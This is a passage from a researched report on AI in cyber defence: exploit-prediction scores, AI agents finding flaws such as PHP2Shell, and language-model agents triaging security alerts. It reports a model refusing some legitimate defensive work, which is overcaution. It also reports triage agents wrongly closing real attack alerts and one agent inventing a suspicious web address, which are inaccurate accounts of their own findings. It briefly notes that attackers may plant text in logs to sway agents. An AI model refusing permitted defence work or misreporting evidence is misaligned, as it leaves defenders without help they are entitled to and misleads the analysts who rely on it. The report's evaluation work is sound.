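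Speed alone is a poor warning sign. No person issues several commands a second, but backup programs, administrators' scripts and the AI agents that companies run for their own work all do. An attacker can also tell an agent to slow down. Hugging Face notes that AI lowers the cost of a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign", and such a campaign is expensive mainly when people have to run it. A thief who takes 20 MB a day from one company gets little for the effort, but an agent could do the same at 30 companies at once while keeping each company's daily traffic within its normal range.

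## Forecasting exploitation and finding weaknesses first

An intruder whose activity resembles a company's normal traffic is hard to detect, but still has to get in. Nearly a third of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, and a company does not need to recognise an exploit if it has already fixed the flaw it targets. Machine learning can help by forecasting which published flaws attackers are likely to use, or by finding unpublished ones.

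### A probability for every published flaw

Publicly reported flaws receive a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026. Its figures, as reported in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), show monthly disclosures rising from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Organisations have traditionally ranked flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates their severity from 0 to 10, but attackers ignore most of the severe ones. Fixing everything rated 7.0 or higher can mean fixing more than half of all published flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

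The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each flaw a daily estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days, along with a percentile that ranks it against all the others, according to Radical Notion's *What is EPSS?*. The percentile can mislead because attackers exploit only a few per cent of published flaws in any month, so a flaw can outrank 90% of the others and still have a very low probability. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains EPSS, and the security firm Empirical Security computes the scores.

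EPSS is a supervised classifier trained on flaws instead of files. Its labels come from security companies that share records of attacks on known flaws. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the paper on version 3, describes the first version as a logistic regression simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Version 3 uses boosted decision trees, like the EMBER file classifier, and 1,477 features of each flaw, including its age, vendor and type, phrases from its description, its severity ratings, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. According to F5 Labs, one of the companies that supply attack data, whether a flaw lets an attacker run code has a large effect on its score, probably because this feature is more common among the exploited flaws in the training data.

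Empirical Security released version 5 on 15 June 2026. It scores all of the more than 318,000 published flaws and has a better classifier for finding exploit code on public sites. The firm also refined the calibration, which lets people read the scores as probabilities. If the scores are well calibrated, attackers exploit about one in 20 of the flaws that score 0.05. If an organisation has ten such flaws and they are independent, there is about a 40% chance that somebody exploits at least one of them within the month. The attack could happen anywhere in the world, so the organisation still has to judge whether attackers can reach its own copy.

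### Coverage and efficiency

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 unpatched flaws, and attackers will exploit 20 of them in the next 30 days. It fixes the 40 with the highest scores, and 14 of these are among the 20. Coverage, another name for the detection rate, is the share of exploited flaws that it fixed, 14 out of 20, or 70%. Efficiency, another name for precision, is the share of its fixes that went to exploited flaws, 14 out of 40, or 35%. Forty flaws chosen at random would have included, on average, fewer than one of the 20.

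FIRST's guide *The EPSS Model* compares two rules using flaws scored on 1 October 2023 and the exploitation that followed over 30 days.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7.0 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS version 3 score of 0.1 or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The severity rule covers more of the exploited flaws but requires 21 times as much patching, and 96 of every 100 of its fixes go to flaws with no observed attacks that month. An organisation that wants more coverage from EPSS can lower its threshold and patch more flaws.

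Empirical Security grades newer versions with a single score, which is higher when a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect model would score 1. Random guessing would score about 0.025, which suggests that the score is the area under the curve of efficiency against coverage, and that about 2.5% of the flaws, or 8,000, were under attack. On data from 4 May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633, 23% higher than version 4's 0.514. The firm sells services built on the model, and nobody outside it appears to have repeated the comparison. Some of the gain may also come from newer training data, since version 4 dates from March 2025 and attackers' preferences change over time, as malware does.

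### What a forecast misses

Both measures depend on what counts as exploitation. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) refers to evidence of around 12,000 exploited flaws every month. Google Threat Intelligence Group recorded 141 in the first eight months of 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year. The EPSS data includes any sign of activity against a flaw of any age, so automated probing of a ten-year-old flaw can count.

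The choice has a large effect on efficiency. Suppose a model flagged 4% of the flaws disclosed in August 2026, the same share as in the example, and again caught 70% of those that attackers would exploit. The organisation would have 430 flaws to fix, and at Google's rate of 0.23%, attackers would exploit about 17 of them. Efficiency would fall from 35% to 4% because the base rate is lower. Google's rate will rise as attackers exploit more of the year's flaws, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

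The coordination centre CERT/CC criticised version 2 of EPSS because outsiders could not check its code and data. This matters less if an organisation can check the scores against later exploitation. But the exploitation data that EPSS uses for training and testing come from private sensors, which record attacks that someone already knows how to recognise. If attackers exploit a flaw without triggering any of these sensors, EPSS is trained as if nobody had exploited it.

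AI may also be weakening one of EPSS's best clues, the existence of public exploit code. Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) describes giving GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, the advisory and patch for hundreds of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Windows and Linux kernels, with no existing exploit to copy. The model reached at least a reproducible crash on more than 200 flaws, at a median cost of $25.42. For 80% of the flaws where it built a working exploit, no exploit was public. A crash is much less than control of a machine, and Anyday Security, which offers the exploits to customers, does not report how many attempts went further. Still, if attackers can privately build exploits this cheaply, the absence of a published one is less reassuring than it was when EPSS collected most of its training data.

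EPSS's most basic limit is that it scores entries in a catalogue, so an unreported flaw has no score. According to Markovic, attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025. Over eight months, that makes about 88 of Google's 141 exploited flaws. A forecast made on the day these flaws were published would have come too late for the earliest victims, though it could still help everyone else.

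### Four clocks for the same race

A forecast is also useful only if it leaves time to act. Estimates of the time between disclosure and attack range from days to hours to negative values, largely because they measure between different events. The longest series comes from Google and its incident-response business Mandiant. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) gives yearly values that fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021–22, five in 2023, minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. It calls them medians, but Google Cloud and Help Net Security both describe a mean. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures how soon a flaw enters the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, while FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* measures how soon somebody has an exploit.

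| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Minus 7 days, mean for 2025 (Google Cloud) | Release of the patch | First known exploitation |
| 5.0 days, median (Rapid7) | Publication of the flaw | Entry in the US catalogue |
| 10 hours, median (FoxxeLabs) | Publication of the flaw | First working exploit |
| 4 days, one flaw in 2026 (Markovic) | Publication of the flaw | First group seen exploiting it |

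All four could be true at once. Google's figure covers only flaws that attackers went on to exploit, so it does not mean the average flaw is under attack a week before its patch. Means are also sensitive to extremes. One zero-day exploited for 300 days before its patch would offset 30 flaws first exploited ten days after theirs. The estimate that 88 of 141 exploited flaws were zero-days is better evidence that attackers often exploit flaws before they are patched.

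Rapid7's median can hardly go below zero, because the catalogue normally lists flaws that already have a public number. It measures how quickly officials confirm an attack, so its fall from 8.5 days to 5.0 may partly reflect officials working faster. The mean also fell, from 61.0 days to 28.5. It is much higher than the median because some flaws enter the catalogue long after publication.

The ten-hour figure is the weakest. FoxxeLabs credits it to Mandiant's 2026 report, but Google Cloud's summary of that report does not include it, and a working exploit has not necessarily been used in an attack. FoxxeLabs also writes that attackers exploit 28.3% of disclosed vulnerabilities within 24 hours. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about 3,000 of the flaws disclosed in August 2026 alone, but Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months. The percentage makes sense only as a share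 of the flaws that attackers exploit.

Attackers seem to be getting faster at using flaws that already have patches. A patch shows where the flaw was, and Google's researchers think it possible that attackers are using language models to compare patched and unpatched versions. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, quotes their conclusion that rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws drove the rise in 2026, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Meanwhile, *The find-fix asymmetry* puts the average repair time for serious flaws at roughly 48 to 76 days, with little change over the years. That average includes many flaws that no attacker wants, so it is not directly comparable with Google's series. Forecasting can help because an organisation could repair a few flaws in two days if it knew which ones attackers were likely to exploit.

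### How an agent finds a flaw and proves it

If defenders find and fix a flaw before attackers discover it, they avoid the race to patch it before it is exploited. For years the main automated method of finding flaws was fuzzing, which bombards a program with malformed input. An AI agent works more like a human researcher. It has the source code, a command line and often a hint about where to look, such as a list of recent changes. It reads a function, guesses what input would break it, such as a length the code never checks, and writes a test that sends that input.

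The agent then runs the test on a copy of the program built with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. If the program runs normally, the agent reads the output, revises its guess and tries again. If the sanitizer reports an error, the agent has a reproducible case to put in its report.

This last step is a large advantage over anomaly detection, where an analyst has to work out what a high score means. The maintainer can run the same input and watch the program fail. But a crash proves only that there is a mistake, and showing that an attacker could use it to take control may take much more work. Flaws in a program's logic, such as the skipped login check that Google found criminals preparing to exploit in 2026, may not crash anything, so the agent needs a different test for each.

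Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's vulnerability hunters at Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind, was an early demonstration. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) describes how the team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and browsers, and asked it to look for related mistakes that remained. The agent found that one function did not handle a special column number, −1, and could therefore write outside its own memory, and it ran a test that caused a crash. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it had reached an official release. The team later ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the same flaw.

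In July 2025, Google reported that its threat analysts had signs that someone was about to exploit a flaw in SQLite but did not know what the flaw was. Big Sleep used those clues to find it, and the developers fixed it before any known attack. Google's *A summer of security* (2025) describes this as predicting an imminent exploit. The case comes closer to foresight than anything EPSS does, but it depended on the analysts' clues, and the account is Google's own.

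### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their software.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Better exploitation still helps a programme for finding flaws, because maintainers have limited time and a working exploit is the strongest evidence that a flaw deserves their attention.

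### PHP2Shell, from audit to aftermath

The PHP flaws made public in October 2026 show what that kind of proof can do. PHP is the programming language behind WordPress, Drupal and many other website systems, and the security firm Wiz estimates that about 70% of websites run on it. Two flaws in the language itself, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on the server without a password.

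Both flaws involved poor cleanup after an error. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. In one flaw, as The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains, a request that reached this limit at exactly the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared internal data that PHP might later treat as valid. In the other, a fatal error left references to memory that PHP had already released. In the right conditions, an attacker could send another request that used these leftovers to take control.

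According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), a PHP developer noticed signs of the memory-limit problem during a security audit in 2024. Nobody had shown that it could lead to an attack, and every proposed fix had some drawback in speed, compatibility or maintenance, so the work repeatedly stalled. The PHP Foundation itself called the delay a structural failure, and it wants the companies that depend on PHP to pay for more security work (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

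On 30 July 2026, Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif began studying PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the programme as giving open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. Austin steered GPT-5.6 Sol with knowledge of PHP's earlier bugs, and the model helped to interpret failed tests and suggest the next experiment. On 11 August, Calif reported a way to attack PHP. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz later submitted related findings, made with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Austin warns that generic prompts will not lead a model to every flaw.

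AI's main contribution was therefore to prove that the memory problem was dangerous. A person had seen signs of it two years earlier, but fixing it did not become a high enough priority until there was a demonstrated attack.

The maintainers wrote and tested fixes in secret and planned to release them at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. On 20 October, however, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate, with a wrong severity score but no technical details, and PHP brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread after the firm removed it. At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the official release, the software supplier Chainguard released packages that contained the fixes. Anyone could have compared these packages with the old ones to see what had changed. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*,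 describes the chief executive's defence that reports of attacks justified the early release, and argues that those reports do not hold up.

Government bodies and media organisations took sites offline as a precaution before the patches arrived, so an offline site had not necessarily been hacked. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that temporarily limited access.

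*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That is probably true, but the margin was narrower than the claim suggests. On 17 October, a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded what looked like an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. Amazon does not know how the sender had learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Calif's report came 67 days before the attempt, but the patch came four days after it. If the attempt was a working exploit, PHP2Shell was a zero-day by Google's definition, even though its discoverers already knew about it.

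Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity soon after the release and notes that many servers run outdated PHP. But the expected wave of break-ins did not come. In late October, the security analyst Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but of no breach at a real organisation, and thought none of the public exploits worked. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, also judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

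Nobody can tell how much credit early discovery deserves. Owners patched quickly because the warnings were alarming, but Sanabria also attributes the outcome to luck, because the flaws are very hard to exploit. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, and that one of the patches completed an earlier PHP2Shell fix. By December, Irei was asking whether the industry had overreacted. Owners who took their sites offline for a few hours may think so, but on 21 October they could not have known that few people would be able to reproduce the exploit.

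### Finding faster than fixing

Finding flaws first is most useful against attacks that detectors are worst at catching. Wiz showed that attackers could also use PHP2Shell to read credentials from a server's memory. As with Heartbleed, such a leak might produce no behaviour that a detector could flag. A patch stops the attack without anyone having to recognise it, and it cannot raise a false alarm.

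How many attacks early discovery prevents depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws. Suppose a program has 200 exploitable flaws and its maker fixes ten. If attackers search at random, each flaw they find has a 5% chance of being one of those ten, so the fixes prevent few attacks. But if attackers use similar models and look in similar places, the overlap could be much larger, and each fix would prevent more attacks. Three teams found related problems in PHP within a few months, which is some evidence of overlap. The evidence is limited because two of the teams, Calif and Wiz, used the same model, and the third, OpenAI, made it.

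Fixes also lag far behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and many reports were probably recent. But if the 217 fixes took the seven months since Glasswing began, fixing the rest at the same pace would take about 13 years.

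Maintainers cannot easily handle reports faster. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who give no verdict on a report until one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. An agent that supplies a reproducible crash saves them some of that work, but it helps less with the harder part, which for PHP was choosing a fix that would not slow down or break the software that depends on PHP. Wiz also used its models to check the patches, and one patch still turned out to be incomplete.

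According to Markovic, half of the vulnerabilities that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers attribute the difference mainly to people directing their agents at targets such as infrastructure and the boundaries between privilege levels. They add that public data undercounts vulnerabilities found by AI, because the catalogue has no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a catalogue number.

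Publishing a flaw can help attackers until owners install the fix. In early 2026, an AI research agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Within four days of its public disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more groups were too. They stole data and installed malware and cryptocurrency miners. Attackers might eventually have found the flaw themselves, in which case the disclosure gave customers a chance to patch. But for customers who had not patched by the fourth day, the defenders' discovery probably made attacks come sooner.

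Attackers can also run the same searches, as the group that included two undergraduates did, and they don't have to wait for maintainers. Defenders have to get every serious flaw fixed and the fix installed on every machine, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works against one target. Defenders do have some advantages, including the full source code of their own products, the freedom to test openly, and early access to models such as Mythos Preview. Anyday Security's results with a downloadable model suggest that this early access is a temporary advantage.

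Finding a flaw can also improve detection while the repair is under way. Wiz used its models to identify the patterns that a PHP2Shell attack would leave, and Anyday Security suggests running an exploit in a laboratory to see whether a company's detectors notice it. This work gives defenders a signature or behaviour rule for an attack nobody has seen, before criminals use it widely. Someone at the SOC still has to decide which of the resulting alerts are real.

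## Language models as security analysts

When any detector raises an alert, an analyst at the SOC still has to find out what caused it, usually by looking up records in several other systems. Practitioners call this work alert triage, and security companies now sell AI agents to do it. These agents search an organisation's logs, then close the alert as harmless or escalate it to a person.

### One alert from arrival to verdict

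*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) condenses the record of one investigation. A detection rule had reported a successful login to an employee's mailbox and rated the login 3 out of 15 for severity. The agent started with the login's time, account and internal source address. Its tools could fetch other alerts from the same rule or machine, search the logs for a user or address, and count how often something happened.

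The agent looked up the account's recent history and found seven successful logins from the same address within three minutes. It concluded with 0.95 confidence that a script was using the account, because a person would not log in that often. The system then has a second copy of the model look for faults in the conclusion, showing it the evidence but not the first copy's reasoning. This copy objected that the logs contained no failed logins or logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same record. A third copy weighed the two positions and correctly closed the alert as harmless.

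The anomaly detector in the earlier example gave a new backup a score of 312, but an analyst still had to find out what had caused it. A language model agent could search the machine's records for newly installed software and report that a backup program had started that night. It also has general knowledge that nobody has to write into a rule, such as the fact that mail programs reconnect often.

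The explanation has limits, however, because a thief who took over the employee's computer and opened the mail program would have left the same seven logins.

### Reasoning and recall

A language model's general knowledge might also let it recognise attacks that appear in no training set. A model that knows how mail servers normally behave could flag one that opens a command prompt, even if nobody had written a rule for it. This is plausible because most zero-day attacks follow familiar steps once the attacker is inside.

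Testing whether language models can analyze new attacks is difficult because their training text includes public incident reports, detection rules and solutions to security exercises. A correct answer about a published attack may therefore come from memory. Researchers can test a classifier on an attack family left out of its training data, but retraining a large language model without every text that mentions an attack is impractical.

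Suppose an agent receives logs from the SUNBURST attack and reports that the backdoor waited about two weeks before becoming active. It could have worked that out from the logs or remembered it from FireEye's analysis. Researchers could test this by withholding the logs and asking the same question, or by altering the logs so that the wait was three days. An agent that still answered "two weeks" would be relying on memory.

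Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a test from public training exercises and changed them to make it harder for models to answer from memory. They reworded the descriptions, replaced the names of companies and users with general terms, and gave the evidence files neutral names. They also rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer, for example by asking whether there was any evidence of a port scan instead of which address had carried it out. As a further check, they used exercises published after the models' training ended. Of the 11 models they tested, recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than their predecessors on complex incidents, though all had plenty of room to improve.

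A newly published exercise can use an old method of attack. Solving one shows that a model can analyze an unfamiliar incident made up of familiar techniques, which is most of what an analyst does. It is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a method that nobody has described.

### From exam questions to log searches

Language models' scores on security analysis questions were low in 2025. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali et al., 2025) tested models on 609 multiple-choice questions about records of malware running in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. Each question had up to ten options, and a model had to select all the correct ones and no others. The models got 23–34% of the questions right, far better than guessing, since a question with ten options has 1,023 possible answers. They scored 43–53% on questions about written threat reports.

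*OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises this design for largely reducing a SOC's work to multiple-choice prompts. The malware questions include detailed logs, but the model still learns from the answer options what to look for.

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected the logs in 57 database tables. An agent had to write its own queries to answer 589 questions, with no options to choose from. Each question started from one alert and asked about something connected to another. A correct answer scored 1 point. A wrong answer scored 0.4 if it included the finding one step before the solution, or 0.16 if it included only the finding two steps before. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, about twice GPT-4o's 0.293. Because of the partial credit, the share of questions it answered correctly may have been lower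 than 60.6%. The questions were new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them, but the attacks re-enacted recorded ones, including a ransomware campaign from 2021.

By mid-2026, the strongest models had nearly solved an older exercise. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions that the software company Splunk published with a set of logs in 2017. The questions cover a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. The models answered them first with the logs and other tools, then with only the questions. The table shows the share of available points each model earned.

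| Model | With logs and tools | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Three of the models could earn about half the points without the logs, so their high scores are weaker evidence of investigative skill. Fable 5, Terra and Luna each scored more than 70 points higher with the logs than without them, which is good evidence that they found most of the answers there. It isn't proof, because a model might score badly without the logs by declining to guess, yet still recognise a remembered answer when it saw one in them. The exercise was also easier than investigating from scratch, since 23 of the 31 questions came with the answers to earlier questions.

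### Project Ire and files newer than the model

Microsoft has tested Project Ire, its agent for analysing malware, on files created after its models were trained. The agent first identifies a file's type and maps the order in which its parts can run. It then examines one function at a time with tools such as decompilers, which turn machine code into something more readable, and records each finding. Before it gives a verdict, it can check the claims in its report against those records. In one example, the check found no support for the agent's suggestion that a function was there to hinder analysis. The agent still classified the file correctly, because another part of the program shut down antivirus software.

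Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two tests that the company ran itself. The first used Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. The agent caught 83% of the malicious drivers, with the 2% false-positive rate mentioned earlier. The malicious drivers came from a public catalogue, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

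The second test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify, all created after the models' training had ended. The agent caught 26% of the malicious files, which is useful given that the other tools had failed to classify them, and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. These files were much harder as well as newer, so the fall from 83% to 26% does not measure how much the agent had relied on memory. About 89% of the files that the agent flagged were malicious, but malware was unusually common in the test. These figures imply that slightly more than half of all the files were malicious. If only 1% had been, about 6% of the agent's flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

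Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that the agent had several times been right when it contradicted a human expert. It would be just as useful to know how often the expert was right when they disagreed.

### Real attacks that agents closed

A triage agent's most dangerous mistake is closing an alert about a real attack, because nobody may look at it again. To measure this, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity and had agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, in one of five common designs. The simplest made a few searches and answered. The other four searched step by step, took a majority vote of three investigations, reviewed their own answers, or wrote and answered questions to check them.

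The simplest design did best, but it still wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, compared with 70.2% for the design with checking questions. According to *SIR-Bench*, experienced analysts recognise about 85–90% of real incidents, though that figure comes from different alerts.

Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. The step-by-step agent closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. A search can return nothing because the activity never happened, because the agent searched the wrong hour, or because the telemetry does not exist. The SUNBURST attackers turned off event logging before long sessions of manual work. An agent that treats missing records as a sign of safety could close an alert because the attackers had disabled logging. This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across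 the five designs, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 wrong ones.

Having a model review its own work made the results worse. When an agent reviewed its own answer, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. With checking questions, the model corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 right ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues' own system, which uses three copies of the model, must find positive evidence that an alert is harmless, or search thoroughly, before closing it. It closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about requests that a web server had rejected. Those rules produced no harmless alerts in the sample. A program that escalated everything from those two rules and closed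 the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts, slightly more than the agents did, with no false alarms. Nobody would know in advance to write that program, but Tsegai and colleagues did adjust their agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

The debate between copies may also matter less than the instructions. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first copy working alone had an F1 score of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system. This difference could be due to chance.

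On a second recording with different attacks, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. It missed one alert because it searched for an exact web address that the attacker had tried only once while sweeping many. The search found only the original alert, and all three copies reached the same wrong verdict from that incomplete evidence.

### What each alert costs

Tsegai and colleagues' system took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert, compared with $0.016 for the simplest design. For the organisation in the base-rate example, which has 100,089 alerts a day, the better system would cost about $10,900 a day, or $4 million a year. If its error rates carried over, it would escalate about 1,260 alerts a day, of which 87 would be real, raising precision from 0.09% to about 7%. Spending ten minutes on each escalated alert would take 26 people a full shift, compared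 with about 200 people to spend one minute on every alert.

A smaller model can reduce costs. Qwen3.5 9B, which a company can run on its own hardware, matched GPT-4.1 in the test on 300 alerts.

Spending more per investigation seems to improve results only slightly. Kassianik and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 earned the most points and cost about $0.31 per attempt at a question. When they doubled the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, and it made about eight times as many tool calls as Opus 4.8. They also found that safety filters can hinder defenders. Fable 5 refused at least part of the work in 5 of 93 attempts.

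Vendors advertise larger savings. Stellar Cyber quotes a customer for whom its triage product closes 64% of false positives. That figure is incomplete without the share of alerts about real attacks that the product also closes, since a program that closed every alert would close 100% of false positives.

### With no alert to start from

A triage agent can only investigate what a detector has flagged. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues studied, four could not be detected from the network alerts, so an agent reading those alerts would have missed them. An agent could instead search the raw logs, a practice analysts call threat hunting.

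*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five language models as agents on 26 staged attack campaigns. For each campaign, the agent received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and had to report the exact time of every malicious event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half the malicious events for every attack tactic. Opus 4.6 met that threshold for five of the 13 tactics, and the other models met it for none. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports a later round of the benchmark in which all 11 models failed.

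Simbian, the company behind this test, sells AI tools for SOCs. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, told SecurityBrief US that the problem lay more in missing context and system design than in the models, an explanation that suits Simbian's commercial interests. The scoring is also strict. An agent that found four out of 100 events from one intrusion might have found enough to start an investigation, so finding 3.8% of events could mean detecting a much larger share of intrusions. The list of correct answers came from Sigma rules, which are written by hand and could already match every event on it, so running those rules would have worked better than asking the agent, at least for these attacks.

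Results vary widely between models. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which five models searched about 34,500 records for five signs that an attacker had set up a way to keep access after a restart. One model found all five signs, and another found only one. None raised more than two false alarms. Five signs are too few to rank the models reliably, but the low number of false alarms is encouraging.

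Alerts from detectors also help agents that have raw logs. When Wu and colleagues removed the alerts from their database, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. When they kept only the alerts, it rose to 0.459, partly because they had built the questions from the alerts. But if an attack triggers no alerts, an agent must work without them, as in the test where GPT-4o scored lowest.

### Agents in a working SOC

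*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analysts used on live alerts. Two doctoral students spent 14 months as analysts in a university's security operations center and built the agent to follow the team's own procedure. It could search logs but not change anything. In the last four months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose.

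The analysts reused some or all of the agent's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases. In 15 of the 36 disagreements, the agent was uncertain about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, and the analysts closed the alerts because they knew that students often set up such connections. The agent also made plain mistakes. One alert included a link to information about a piece of malware, and the agent reported that malware as if it had found it on the machine. In another case it invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. On 12 alerts the agent's searches returned nothing, and the analysts added the missing information by hand.

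The three most frequent users estimated that the agent saved them 30–50% of their time. Nobody had timed their work without it, so this is a rough figure. Use of the agent rose sharply after the researchers added screenshots of the original sources to its reports, which analysts could check at a glance.

Going by the published counts, the analysts also accepted all 38 of the agent's "harmless" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody checked them independently, so the study can't show whether any real attacks were missed. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 SOC practitioners. By the end of the university study, one analyst was using the agent on every alert they worked on.

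The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a controlled trial that randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate alerts with or without an AI product from the vendor Dropzone. Those who used the product finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. Dropzone supported the study, though the Alliance states that the company had no influence on its content. Everyone worked on the same two alerts, one about cloud storage and one about a login system, and both had already been escalated. The trial therefore provides good evidence of faster work but very little evidence about how often analysts wrongly close alerts.

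With earlier tools, people made more of the judgements themselves. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a ten-month study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common purpose, at 31%, was to understand a command.

### Acting without approval

Vendors disagree about how much an agent should do by itself. Palo Alto Networks' *Best AI SOC Tools* promotes agents that investigate threats and respond to them without a predetermined script. In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), Mike Nichols of Elastic describes agents clearing the alert queue while people make the decisions. When Elastic's system finds a coverage gap, it drafts a new detection rule and sends it to a person for approval. But Elastic also deploys some rules automatically as soon as someone discloses a driver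 that attackers could abuse, so its approach is closer to automating low-risk steps than to requiring approval for everything.

The researchers who built agents are more cautious. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review of high-impact decisions, partly because attackers may influence the evidence, for instance by planting text in a log. Banstola and colleagues gave their agent read-only access so that a failed run would only waste an investigation.

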